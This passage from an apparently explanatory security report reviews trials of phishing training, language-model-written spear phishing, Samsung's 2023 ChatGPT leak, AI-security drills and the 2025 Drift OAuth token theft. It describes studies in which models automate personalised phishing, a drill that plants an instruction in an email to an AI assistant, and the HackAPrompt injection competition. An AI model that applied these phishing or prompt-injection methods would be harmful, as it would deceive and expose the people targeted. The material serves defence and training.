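Only people who clicked got a lesson. In a typical month that was about a tenth of the staff, so the rest learned nothing from the exercise, although many of them would click later. The 1.7 points is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had never seen a lesson, so the effect on those who had seen one was presumably larger. The average is still the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to pay for the programme.

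Most people who reached a lesson ignored it, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though script-blocking software may have stopped the timer in some cases. People completed only 24% of the lessons. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, which was 23% for people seeing their first lesson and 24% for people who had seen one before.

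The most hopeful result was among people who finished an interactive lesson. Their odds of clicking on a later email were 19% lower than those of people who received interactive lessons but didn't finish one. However, the hospital did not randomly choose who would finish, so those who did may already have been more careful with email.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possible selection effect but offer some evidence against it. If people who finished lessons were simply more careful, those who finished static lessons should also have done better later, but they didn't. Each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click. The argument has some force, but answering every question in a quiz takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so the quiz may have selected more conscientious people. The higher odds after static lessons may also be a selection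 effect, because nobody could complete several lessons without first clicking on several emails. A trial could settle this by requiring a random half of those who click to finish the quiz.

### When one click is enough

Suppose an attacker sends an email to n people and each of them clicks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one click is

$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With 50 recipients and a click rate of 10%, the chance of at least one click is 99.5%. If training lowers the click rate by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, the chance is still 98.7%. The rate would have to fall to 1.4%, lower than for any email in the trial, to give the company even odds of no clicks. The true chances of a click are probably somewhat lower, because real clicks are not quite independent and a suspicious employee may warn colleagues nearby.

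The calculation counts every click as harmful, but most clicks need not be. The victim may still need to enter a password, and the attacker may then need a second proof of identity to log in. Suppose such obstacles stop 19 out of 20 clicks from doing harm. The chance that at least one of the 50 people makes a harmful click is then 22.2% without training and 18.8% with it. Training now removes about 15% of the remaining risk, which may be worth paying for, but the technical measures have already cut the chance from 99.5% to 22.2%.

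Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Such a password manager helps even when an employee does not notice that a login page is fake, because it does not fill in the password there.

Training matters more when the attacker has only one target, such as the administrator of the insurer's customer database. Reducing that person's chance of falling for an attack from 10% to 8.3% prevents one in six of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

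### Other randomised trials

The UC San Diego Health trial covered one employer and used lessons from one supplier. An earlier, longer experiment had a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and showed a training page to half of those who fell for a simulated attack. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. The trained half also entered passwords or took other dangerous steps more often.

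Answers to a questionnaire may explain this result. Among people who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack. The lesson was voluntary, so the experiment did not measure the effect of making people finish it.

The same company took part in a second experiment, which tested the content of a lesson separately from the reminder that comes with it. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, randomly divided 4,554 employees into nine groups and sent each person three simulated phishing emails over several weeks. In one group, people who entered their details on the fake website immediately saw a lesson. In another, they got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager,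 warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. People in the untrained group never learned that they had failed.

Among those who failed and had a chance to improve, 15.0% of the untrained group clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who saw a lesson and 6.6% of those who got a warning. The lesson did not significantly reduce clicking, but the lesson and the warning were about equally effective at reducing how often people entered their details again. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly as a reminder and that its content adds little. However, their comparison groups were small. Ten people without training (7.9%) entered their details on all three occasions, compared with one person with training (0.7%).

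The researchers also tried some obvious ways to improve the training. The lesson worked equally well whether it was delivered immediately or a day later. Forcing people who had failed twice to take the lesson gave no significant improvement, and neither did promising a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email.

All these lessons came after an employee had made a mistake. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested training that everyone assigned to it received in advance. At a US financial technology firm, about 6,000 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, about 6,000 did the same and then practised on sample emails, and 462 had no training until the experiment was over. Once the first two groups had been trained, everyone received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained employees,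 a difference that chance could easily explain.

However, the experiment had only 462 untrained people, so it could have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. A rough 95% interval for the effect of training runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one about 3.5 points higher. There was also weak evidence that training reduced clicks on the hardest emails and increased them on the easy ones, but this too depends on very few untrained people.

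If the true effect were close to zero and varied with the lesson and the workplace, we would expect results ranging from slight harm to slight benefit. These trials measure what further lessons add for people who have already heard the basic advice. Staff in every group at UC San Diego Health took annual courses, and the company in Lain and colleagues' experiments already had an awareness programme. The trials therefore don't show what would happen if an employer stopped mentioning phishing altogether.

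### Why programmes without an untrained group look better

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much better result. During 2024, they sent monthly simulated phishing emails to more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies, all subsidiaries of one European group. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. In January, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The rate roughly halved within six months and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter.

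The study had no untrained group for comparison, and many things besides training changed over the year. The researchers used 31 emails with success rates from 0% to 36%, and the mix differed from month to month. In the summer, about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any week. New employees, who arrived mainly in May and around the end of summer, were less than a tenth of the workforce at those times but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks.

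The choice of email alone could have greatly changed the click rate at UC San Diego Health. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, the rate would have fallen from 30.8% to 1.8% even if nobody had learned anything. An untrained group would have shown the same fall, so the hospital would have known that the training didn't cause it.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email did not fall for another, and take this as evidence that immediate feedback works. But most people would not have failed twice even without feedback. Employees received at most ten emails each, and 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails and learned nothing, 78% of those who failed at all would fail exactly once. The mandatory lessons may still have helped. The researchers had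 already divided the staff at random into 30 groups, so they could have tested this by withholding the lessons from a few groups until the end of the year.

Statistical adjustments can only partly make up for the lack of an untrained group. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so there were no untrained clickers to compare them with. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. This could mean that the experience made people more likely to click, or that some people always click more than others.

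Hydari and colleagues concluded that clicking and seeing the lesson probably raised the chance of the next click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. The estimate depends heavily on the method. A standard method that compares each person with their own average gives a false decrease of 8.8 points, because a click raises the person's average and makes their other results look low beside it. With about ten emails per person, this distortion is large. A simple model that ignores lasting differences between people gives an increase of 11.6 points. Hydari and colleagues combined corrections for both problems to reach their range.

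Those bounds still depend on the models. Everyone in the data who clicked also got a lesson, so the bounds describe the combined effect of the two and do not show that the lessons did harm. The comparison of lesson pages may be more useful to someone designing a programme. The estimated increase was 6.2 points with a plain page, and close to zero with a page that was framed around emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails. However, each page belonged to a particular campaign, so something else about those campaigns might explain the difference.

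### Teaching people to report

Click rates don't measure the benefit of staff reporting phishing emails. If one of 50 recipients reports an email quickly, the security team can delete it from the other 49 inboxes. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so their trial leaves this benefit out.

In their 15-month experiment, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated attacks arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures they estimated that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. Employees kept using the button throughout the experiment, and those who received positive feedback on a correct report later reported more.

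Staff also used the button to report real attacks, and over the last five months their reports led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Software sorted the reports first, so a person had to check only about one and a half emails a day. About a third of the reports were false alarms, or a fifth if spam counts as worth reporting.

A report may still come too late. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click for only nine of them. In those cases the typical lead was about half an hour, so a security team that waits until the afternoon to read its reports will often be too late to act before the first click. Training made no significant difference to this either. The practical lesson is to make reporting easy and automate the response.

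Punishment could undo some of this. *Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a laboratory experiment in which simulated phishing had some training benefit, but certain kinds could harm people's psychological wellbeing. The centre also warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents. That is a reason to be cautious about the warning emails in Lain and colleagues' second experiment, which reduced clicks but also notified the employee's manager.

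Laboratory studies give another reason not to dismiss training. Ho and colleagues note that these studies have generally found larger benefits, and that volunteers in one of them spent 15 minutes on the material. People can evidently learn to spot phishing when they set aside time for it. The difficulty is getting busy employees to do so and then to remember the advice. Earlier studies found that gains in knowledge lasted four or five months at most.

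An employer can also warn people as they read a suspicious email. In Lain and colleagues' first experiment, employees whose mail program displayed a short warning banner above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw no banner. Listing the reasons for suspicion in the banner made no significant difference. The company put these banners only on its simulated emails, so some people may have learned that a banner meant a test. Even so, the reduction is far larger than any the trials found for lessons.

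### Emails written by language models

An email that mentions a person's real work takes time to research and write, so attackers used to reserve such emails for valuable targets. Language models have removed most of that work. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues measured the effect of these emails on about 7,700 people as part of a university's awareness programme. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, and language models running on the researchers' own computers summarised the results and wrote a tailored message.

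Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 3.9%, with little difference between those written by people and those written by models. Emails personalised by models reached 10.0%, and those personalised by people reached 24.2%. The model-personalised emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. An attacker could use a model to write to every employee for less than the cost of paying a person for an afternoon.

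Models did as well as people in a smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% for automated ones with some human help. With about 25 people in a group, these percentages are very uncertain. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used a simple method, with downloadable models and the first five search results, and they regard their figure as a lower bound. Models have also improved considerably since both experiments.

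Personal details make a phishing email more effective only if they are correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers phishing emails that a model had written about their own jobs. The participants knew the emails were fake and said how they would respond, so the results measure intentions rather than real clicks. They said they would click 31.9% of the time when the model was given only their workplace, and 43.0% when it was also given their name, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Mistakes gave some emails away. One participant became suspicious of a message about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

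The fall in reporting is at least as worrying. Among answers other than clicking, the share that chose to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as emails included more personal detail, while the share that chose to delete it rose. If people behave the same way at work, personalised attacks will lead to fewer warnings for everyone else. Each warning may also be less useful. Lain and colleagues found the rest of a campaign by searching for emails similar to the reported one, which will be harder if a model has written a different message to every recipient.

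Czybik and colleagues recommend publishing less information that attackers can link to an email address, adding personalised phishing to awareness training, and using technical safeguards to limit the harm from mistakes. A university that wants its researchers to be easy to find can withhold only some of this information. The trials give little reason to expect much from the training, so most of the protection will have to come from the technical safeguards.

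### How far the comparison with training a model holds

In theory, simulated phishing resembles adversarial training of a model, but the search for the worst attack and the learning that follows are both weaker when the trainees are people.

UC San Diego Health used a mixture of emails because it wanted to compare lures, which was sensible for a trial. A security team testing for the worst case would have sent the vacation email, or a more effective one, every month. Other employers may choose easy emails to meet a click-rate target. In Rozema and Davis's experiment, the click rate rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones, and they warn that a company with a target of around 2% could reach it by sending undemanding tests. A security team judged by such a target has a reason to avoid the emails most likely to fool staff.

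Language models could make it much easier for both attackers and security teams to find convincing emails. That would improve the simulated attacks but not the learning, which mostly failed at the hospital because few people got a lesson and fewer read it. Getting everyone to attend training is not enough either, since the employees at the financial technology firm completed theirs and still clicked about as often as their untrained colleagues.

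Lessons also seem to transfer poorly from one email to the next. Hydari and colleagues found that a previous click raised the chance of another by about 4 percentage points when the next email used none of the same persuasion techniques, and by about 11 when it used exactly the same ones. If lessons had taught employees to recognise a trick, those who had fallen for it once should have resisted it best when it came back.

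The differences between lures are larger than any effect of training, and larger than many differences between people. At UC San Diego Health, the best and worst lures were 29 percentage points apart. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who had clicked on the previous email and people who had not were only about 11 points apart on the next one. An employer can therefore learn more about its exposure by testing which lures work on its staff than by tracking who failed. The hospital, for instance, could announce policy changes only on an internal website and tell staff never to expect a link to them by email.

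The comparison with a model fits the company's mail filter better than its staff. Staff can report attacks that got through, and the filter can use those reports to block similar emails every time, without anyone having to remember a lesson. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and did not mistake any genuine email for phishing. That test is too small to show how many genuine messages the model would block at a company that receives thousands a day.

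## Teaching staff about AI systems: Samsung's leak and the exercises since

In March 2023, engineers at Samsung Electronics gave confidential material to a chatbot without any attacker involved. A mail filter can block an attacker's email, but it cannot prevent this kind of leak.

### Three leaks in less than twenty days

Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at work because it feared leaks. On 11 March its chip division lifted the block so that staff could get to know the technology, but told them to be careful about security and not to enter private information. Within 20 days the company had found three leaks, Jeong (2023) reported in a Korean business magazine article, *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*.

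One employee was getting an error from a program that downloads measurements of chip-making equipment, so they pasted its entire source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. A second pasted in code for finding defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third had recorded a meeting on a phone, transcribed it with an app from the Korean company Naver, and wanted ChatGPT to write the minutes. The meeting's contents had already passed through Naver's app, so a rule about ChatGPT alone would not have kept them inside the company.

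All three were using the chatbot for work it is good at. According to Jeong, the company's notice did not mention source code or meetings, and it offered no safer way to get the same help.

Samsung's loss is easy to overstate. The company told staff that it could not retrieve text from an outside server, and that much is certain. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) adds that OpenAI could at the time use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. But for a competitor to benefit, OpenAI would have had to train a model on the code, and the model would have had to memorise it and reproduce it for that competitor. None of the reports shows that this happened.

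Samsung first responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, which is about a thousand characters of program code or roughly 340 characters of Korean, which usually take three bytes each. The limit stops employees from pasting in a whole program or transcript at once. It does not protect passwords or production figures, which are short enough to fit, and employees can still paste a long file in pieces.

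### The ban, and how Samsung reversed it

On 1 May, Samsung went further and banned generative AI on company computers, tablets, phones and internal networks, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023). Employees who broke the rules risked dismissal. Channels TV (2023) reported that the ban applied to the mobile and appliances division, which is odd because the leaks had happened in the chip division, and Jeong had described the mobile and appliances staff as still barred from ChatGPT in March.

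Samsung called the ban temporary and began building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming. It could only ask employees not to submit company information from their personal devices. It had surveyed staff in April, and 65% of those who answered considered generative AI tools a security risk. They had probably heard about the leaks by then, so the figure is weak evidence of what people believed in March. But it suggests most of them would have learned nothing new from another general warning.

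Employees elsewhere often use AI in ways their employer has not approved. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, nearly half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to breaking their employer's rules on it. In *Oh, Behave!*, a 2025 survey by the US non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security software company CybSafe, 43% admitted giving sensitive work information to AI tools without their employer's knowledge, and 58% of AI users had received no training on the risks. CybSafe benefits from alarming figures because it sells products for changing staff behaviour, but people also tend to under-report their own rule-breaking.

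Samsung has since changed course. On 12 June 2026, after a trial with about 2,500 employees, it introduced the enterprise versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in its mobile and appliances division, according to *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* (Han, 2026). The day before, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reported that the chip division had no launch date yet. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all the company's employees in Korea would get ChatGPT Enterprise, which would include the chip engineers there.

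With an enterprise version, the employer manages the accounts and decides who gets access. OpenAI had said in April 2023 that it would not train on business subscribers' conversations by default. The engineer's faulty program would still leave Samsung's computers, but under a contract and through an account that Samsung controls. An enterprise version probably does more to address the 2023 problem than any warning could, because staff can get the help they wanted without breaking a rule.

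Staff still need to know the rules. Samsung is preparing policies for different jobs, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Song (2026) reported in *Samsung Launches 'AI Transformation' Across All Subsidiaries* that the company has also started AI training with 2,350 chief executives and other executives across the group, and plans to extend it to all employees in 2027. By then, many employees will have had the tools for at least half a year.

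### Different lessons for different jobs

The Samsung engineers needed to know what they could paste and where. That lesson would not help a developer connecting a chatbot to a customer database, or an analyst working out why a model has started giving strange answers.

| Group | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| People who use AI tools | Which tools and accounts the company allows, and what information may go into each. Answers can be wrong, and a document can contain instructions meant for the assistant. Whom to tell after a mistake. |
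| People who build AI applications | Where the training data comes from and who can change it. A language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. How to limit the application's accounts, and what to log. |
| Security staff | What normal prompts and answers look like. How to restrict a model without destroying evidence. How to tell an attack from an ordinary loss of accuracy, and how to return to an earlier version. |

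A drill for users could recreate the situation at Samsung. The security team writes a faulty program containing invented customer names and a unique string of characters, and asks engineers to fix it by the end of the afternoon. Monitoring software on the company's computers checks whether the string has gone to an unapproved service. Engineers pass if they use the approved account, or if they cut the program down to a few harmless lines that still produce the error. Unlike a quiz, the drill tests whether people follow the rule while trying to finish a task, not just whether they remember it. The drill will miss anyone who photographs the screen with a personal phone.

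To test the developers of the insurer's email assistant, a colleague could put a harmless instruction in a test email, asking the assistant to look up a second, invented customer. The developers fail if the lookup works. They should pass only if the assistant's account has no permission to open the second record, because even if the model ignores this wording, an attacker can try many others.

Security staff need practice with evidence they may never have seen. When an attack consists of ordinary language, there may be no infected computer to disconnect and no hostile internet address to block, according to *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025). The paper comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon and IBM. It advises responders to slow or restrict access to the model, filter sensitive data out of its answers and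 save the prompts and responses for investigators. Afterwards they have to find out which decisions the model influenced and test its behaviour over time, because they cannot confirm recovery just by checking that a malicious file has gone.

The bus company could rehearse this with its hiring model. An organiser announces that one college's graduates have scored much lower since the last update, then hands out logs, training records and interview results in stages. The team has to decide whether to restore the old classifier and which applicants to reconsider. In some runs the cause should be innocent, such as a change in the software that reads résumés, so that staff don't learn to assume every fault is an attack. The organiser can record how long the team took to restore the classifier and how many of the affected applicants it found.

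CoSAI uses Samsung's leak to argue that investigators need to analyse the history of prompts, which they can do only if the company can get it. When employees use private accounts, the history belongs to them and the chatbot's supplier, which is another practical reason to provide an approved service.

### What the guidance asks for

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), now the Cyber SI Profile, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It divides the subject into three areas, which are protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It gives each recommendation a priority in each area, from 1 (highest) to 3.

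Training for all staff (entry PR.AT-01) has priority 1 in all three areas. Employees should learn about the limits of models, adversarial inputs, AI-enabled phishing and concept drift, which occurs when changes in the world make a model's training data out of date. Analysts should also learn to spot invented or manipulated answers before acting on them. Megas and colleagues also want employers to update and repeat the training often enough to keep up with the technology.

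Training for specialists (PR.AT-02) also has priority 1 for AI-based defence and for resisting AI-enabled attacks, but only priority 2 for people who protect AI systems. That ranking is hard to defend, because an engineer who doesn't understand prompt injection may give an assistant access to every customer's file, whereas a recruiter who has never heard of concept drift does limited harm. For specialists who use AI in defence, the draft suggests topics including prompt injection, attacks on machine learning and AI forensics. It also suggests simulations for people who detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks.

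The training entries barely touch on what went wrong at Samsung. They mention chatbot use once, in a sentence about phishing and social engineering. The advice to keep sensitive data out of prompts is in a separate entry on data security, where someone planning training could easily miss it. Other entries are useful for planning drills. One calls for incident plans that cover how to reduce a model's access to data and tools, find the problem in logs, and restore earlier versions of the model and possibly of its dataset.

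The profile is unfinished, and NIST planned to follow the December 2025 text with a first full public draft in 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes a January discussion about adding worked examples and more specific guidance on risk. Worked examples would help employers who agree that staff should be "aware" of adversarial inputs but don't know what to teach, for example, a receptionist.

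CoSAI is more specific about jobs, describing the work of leaders, engineers, operations staff, compliance staff and the teams that test systems by attacking them. It says those testers should understand both security and how models learn, and operations staff should watch prompts as well as network traffic for unusual patterns. But it omits ordinary users, even though its own example is about engineers using a chatbot to do their jobs.

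From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to do what they could to ensure that staff working with those systems had enough "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The level required depended on what staff already knew and how they used the system, so the bus company's recruiters and data scientists would have needed different lessons. The article prescribed no syllabus, exam or number of training hours.

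In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage such training. Employers should check the Act as amended in July 2026 before relying on a guide from 2025.

### Rehearsals and games

No one seems to have published a controlled study of whether training people about threats to AI systems changes what they do at work. Organisers of exercises have mostly measured other things.

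In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented incident without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists from government and companies took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia. CISA held a second exercise in September at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, with an incident set in the financial sector.

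CISA used both exercises to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should report about an incident, such as which AI system is affected and what the attacker did, and explains how CISA handles and shares the information. Reporting is voluntary. The exercises were meant to find out where cooperation between organisations would break down, so a written procedure is a sensible result. They were not designed to measure learning, so even if the second group had responded faster than the first, the new scenario could have been the reason.

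*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023) describes an online competition in which more than 2,800 people tried to make language models print a set phrase despite the developer's instructions. They wrote more than 600,000 prompts across ten increasingly difficult levels. About 8% of attempts in the practice area succeeded, compared with 83% of those entered for a score. Players could test prompts in practice and enter only the ones that worked, so the difference may not reflect rapid learning.

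The competition measured how well attacks worked against three models, and the results convincingly show that developers cannot rely on written instructions to control a model. It did not measure whether the players went on to build safer applications. An employer that uses such a game for training could check this by sending the insurer's test email a month later and seeing whether the developers who played had restricted the assistant's account.

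## Controlling what connected software may reach: the stolen Drift tokens of 2025

The insurer's developers can restrict their assistant's account, but anyone who steals the account's credentials gets whatever access the account still has. In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials for a chatbot called Drift to copy customer records from companies that had installed it.

### How the theft unfolded

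Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, lets them connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Most of the timeline comes from a warning by staff of Google and its security firm Mandiant, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and from Mandiant's later findings about the break-in at Salesloft itself, published in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

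| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | The attackers get into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code, and download some of it |
| Before 8 August | They enter Drift's cloud environment and take the tokens that connect Drift to its customers' other services |
| 8 to 18 August | They use the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce databases |
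| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, and revokes them |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still missing |

The attackers mostly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys, which customers sometimes paste into support requests.

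Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. That figure includes companies whose defences held, though later articles often call it the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported that nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were affected, more than 20 of them security vendors. The true number of breaches is probably between 40 and 700.

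Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, published a detailed account of its own case. The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database on the evening of 12 August. They spent several days working out what it contained, then copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August. It found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

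### Why a stolen token works

OAuth is a standard that lets one program use another without knowing anyone's password. Suppose an administrator at the insurer connects a website chatbot to the customer database. The administrator logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and approves a list of things the chatbot may do. The database then gives the chatbot an access token, a string of characters that represents this approval, and the chatbot sends it with every request. Access tokens often expire within hours, so the database may also supply a refresh token, which the chatbot can exchange for a new access token without the administrator having to approve it again.

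Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on identity for AI agents, explains that they carry no cryptographic proof that the sender is the rightful holder. The database checks only that the token is genuine and still valid. It does not require a password or code, because the administrator supplied those when approving the connection. The Drift thieves therefore bypassed multi-factor authentication, as Konthalapally notes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*. Phishing training at the affected companies would not have helped either, since nobody there had to click on anything.

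### What each control would have changed

Some of the companies had already stopped using Drift. The security company Zscaler stopped in July, but its token was still active because the company planned to retire the token at the end of August, after checking that nothing depended on it. Trend Micro reports that the attackers also breached SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, and infers that nobody had properly deactivated its token. By contrast, Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, according to its parent company Sophos (2025). An inventory of connected applications, with an owner and an end date for each, would have protected former customers, but it would only have helped current customers learn sooner where to look.

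Narrow scopes would have helped current customers more. A scope is a permission attached to a token, such as permission to read support cases. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which probably doesn't require reading years of old cases. Without that permission, the stolen token would have exposed none of them. Sophos went further and ran Drift with no direct connection to Salesforce.

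Short token lifetimes would have given only limited protection. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of its connected services every week. The attackers waited about four and a half days between their first login and the main export, so a weekly change on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of interrupting them. But the export took only three minutes, and they could have done it on the first day if they had known about the deadline. They had also stolen refresh tokens, which are meant to outlast short-lived access tokens. Anyone who still had access to Drift's store of tokens could have taken the new ones.

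The best evidence is for address restrictions, which make a service accept a token only from approved internet addresses. Drift had published the addresses its servers used, and the identity software company Okta had configured Salesforce to reject connections from anywhere else. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers tried to use Okta's token from another address and failed. Okta has an interest in appearing secure, but the feature that stopped the attackers belongs to Salesforce. Okta says similar restrictions protected it again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that this theft gave them access to the tokens of more than 200 organisations.

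Address restrictions worked because the attackers connected from their own rented machines. They had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might well have come from an approved address. Okta also recommends tying each token to one program with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program signs its requests with a private key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. This protection could also fail if the supplier stores the key beside the token, because a thief may take both.

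An alert about unusual bulk reads would have come too late for staff at Cloudflare to act on, since few security teams could respond within three minutes. Software could instead have automatically paused any large export by an account that normally reads one record at a time. An alert about the first login from an unfamiliar address would have given people more than four days to react. Salesforce warned Zscaler about unauthorised addresses, but only a week after the thefts had ended.

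Giving each service its own identity makes a theft easier to investigate and clean up, though it would not have prevented this one. Cloudflare had a separate account for Drift, which it could disable, and Larsen and colleagues advised companies to check their logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection's user. If Drift had shared an account with five other programs, investigators would have had to work out which program made each request, and disabling the account would have cut off the other five too.

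At Cloudflare, revocation, which cancels a token before it expires, came three days after the main export. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that revoking its token "didn't really matter by that point". The email tokens stayed valid for longer. The attackers used some on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google revoked the tokens 19 days later. Salesloft could not cancel every connection itself. Customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key, a fixed code that works much like a password for a program, had to revoke the key at that service.

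Customers could do little about the original break-in, which began more than four months before the thefts. Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them (Jadhav, 2026). A buyer could use the guidelines to ask a supplier more specific questions, such as where it stores customers' tokens and how fast it can revoke them all.

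### What scope and lifetime do to the number of records

The figures in this example are illustrative. The insurer has 600,000 customer records and a website chatbot that talks to 240 different customers a day, or ten an hour. A broad token can read every record, while a narrow one can read only those of customers who have used the chat in the past 24 hours. The attacker steals the token once and needs a few minutes to copy everything it can reach. The token then either expires after an hour or works for ten days until the insurer revokes it.

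| Records the token can read | Exposed if it lasts one hour | Exposed if it lasts ten days |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Customers from the past 24 hours of chats | 250 | 2,640 |

With the narrow token, the attacker gets 240 records immediately, plus the record of each new customer who starts a chat while the token works. That adds ten records in an hour or 2,400 in ten days. The broad token's lifetime makes no difference, because the attacker has everything within minutes. The insurer should therefore narrow the scope first, which alone cuts the exposure by a factor of more than 200. Shortening the lifetime then cuts the remaining exposure roughly tenfold.

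If the attacker stays inside the supplier's systems and steals a fresh token every hour for ten days, short-lived narrow tokens also expose 2,640 records. The narrow scope still limits the exposure, but the short lifetime no longer does.

A token this narrow is hard to get because many services offer a scope such as "read customers" but not "read this customer until tomorrow". NIST points to a newer extension of OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions, but the service holding the data has to support it. Where it doesn't, the insurer could put its own small program between the chatbot and the database to check each request against the list of recent chats. That program would hold a broad token and need careful protection.

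### Agents that act for employees

A website chatbot does roughly the same job every day, so the permissions it needs are fairly easy to list. An AI agent that works for an employee is harder to restrict, because the employee may ask it for almost anything.

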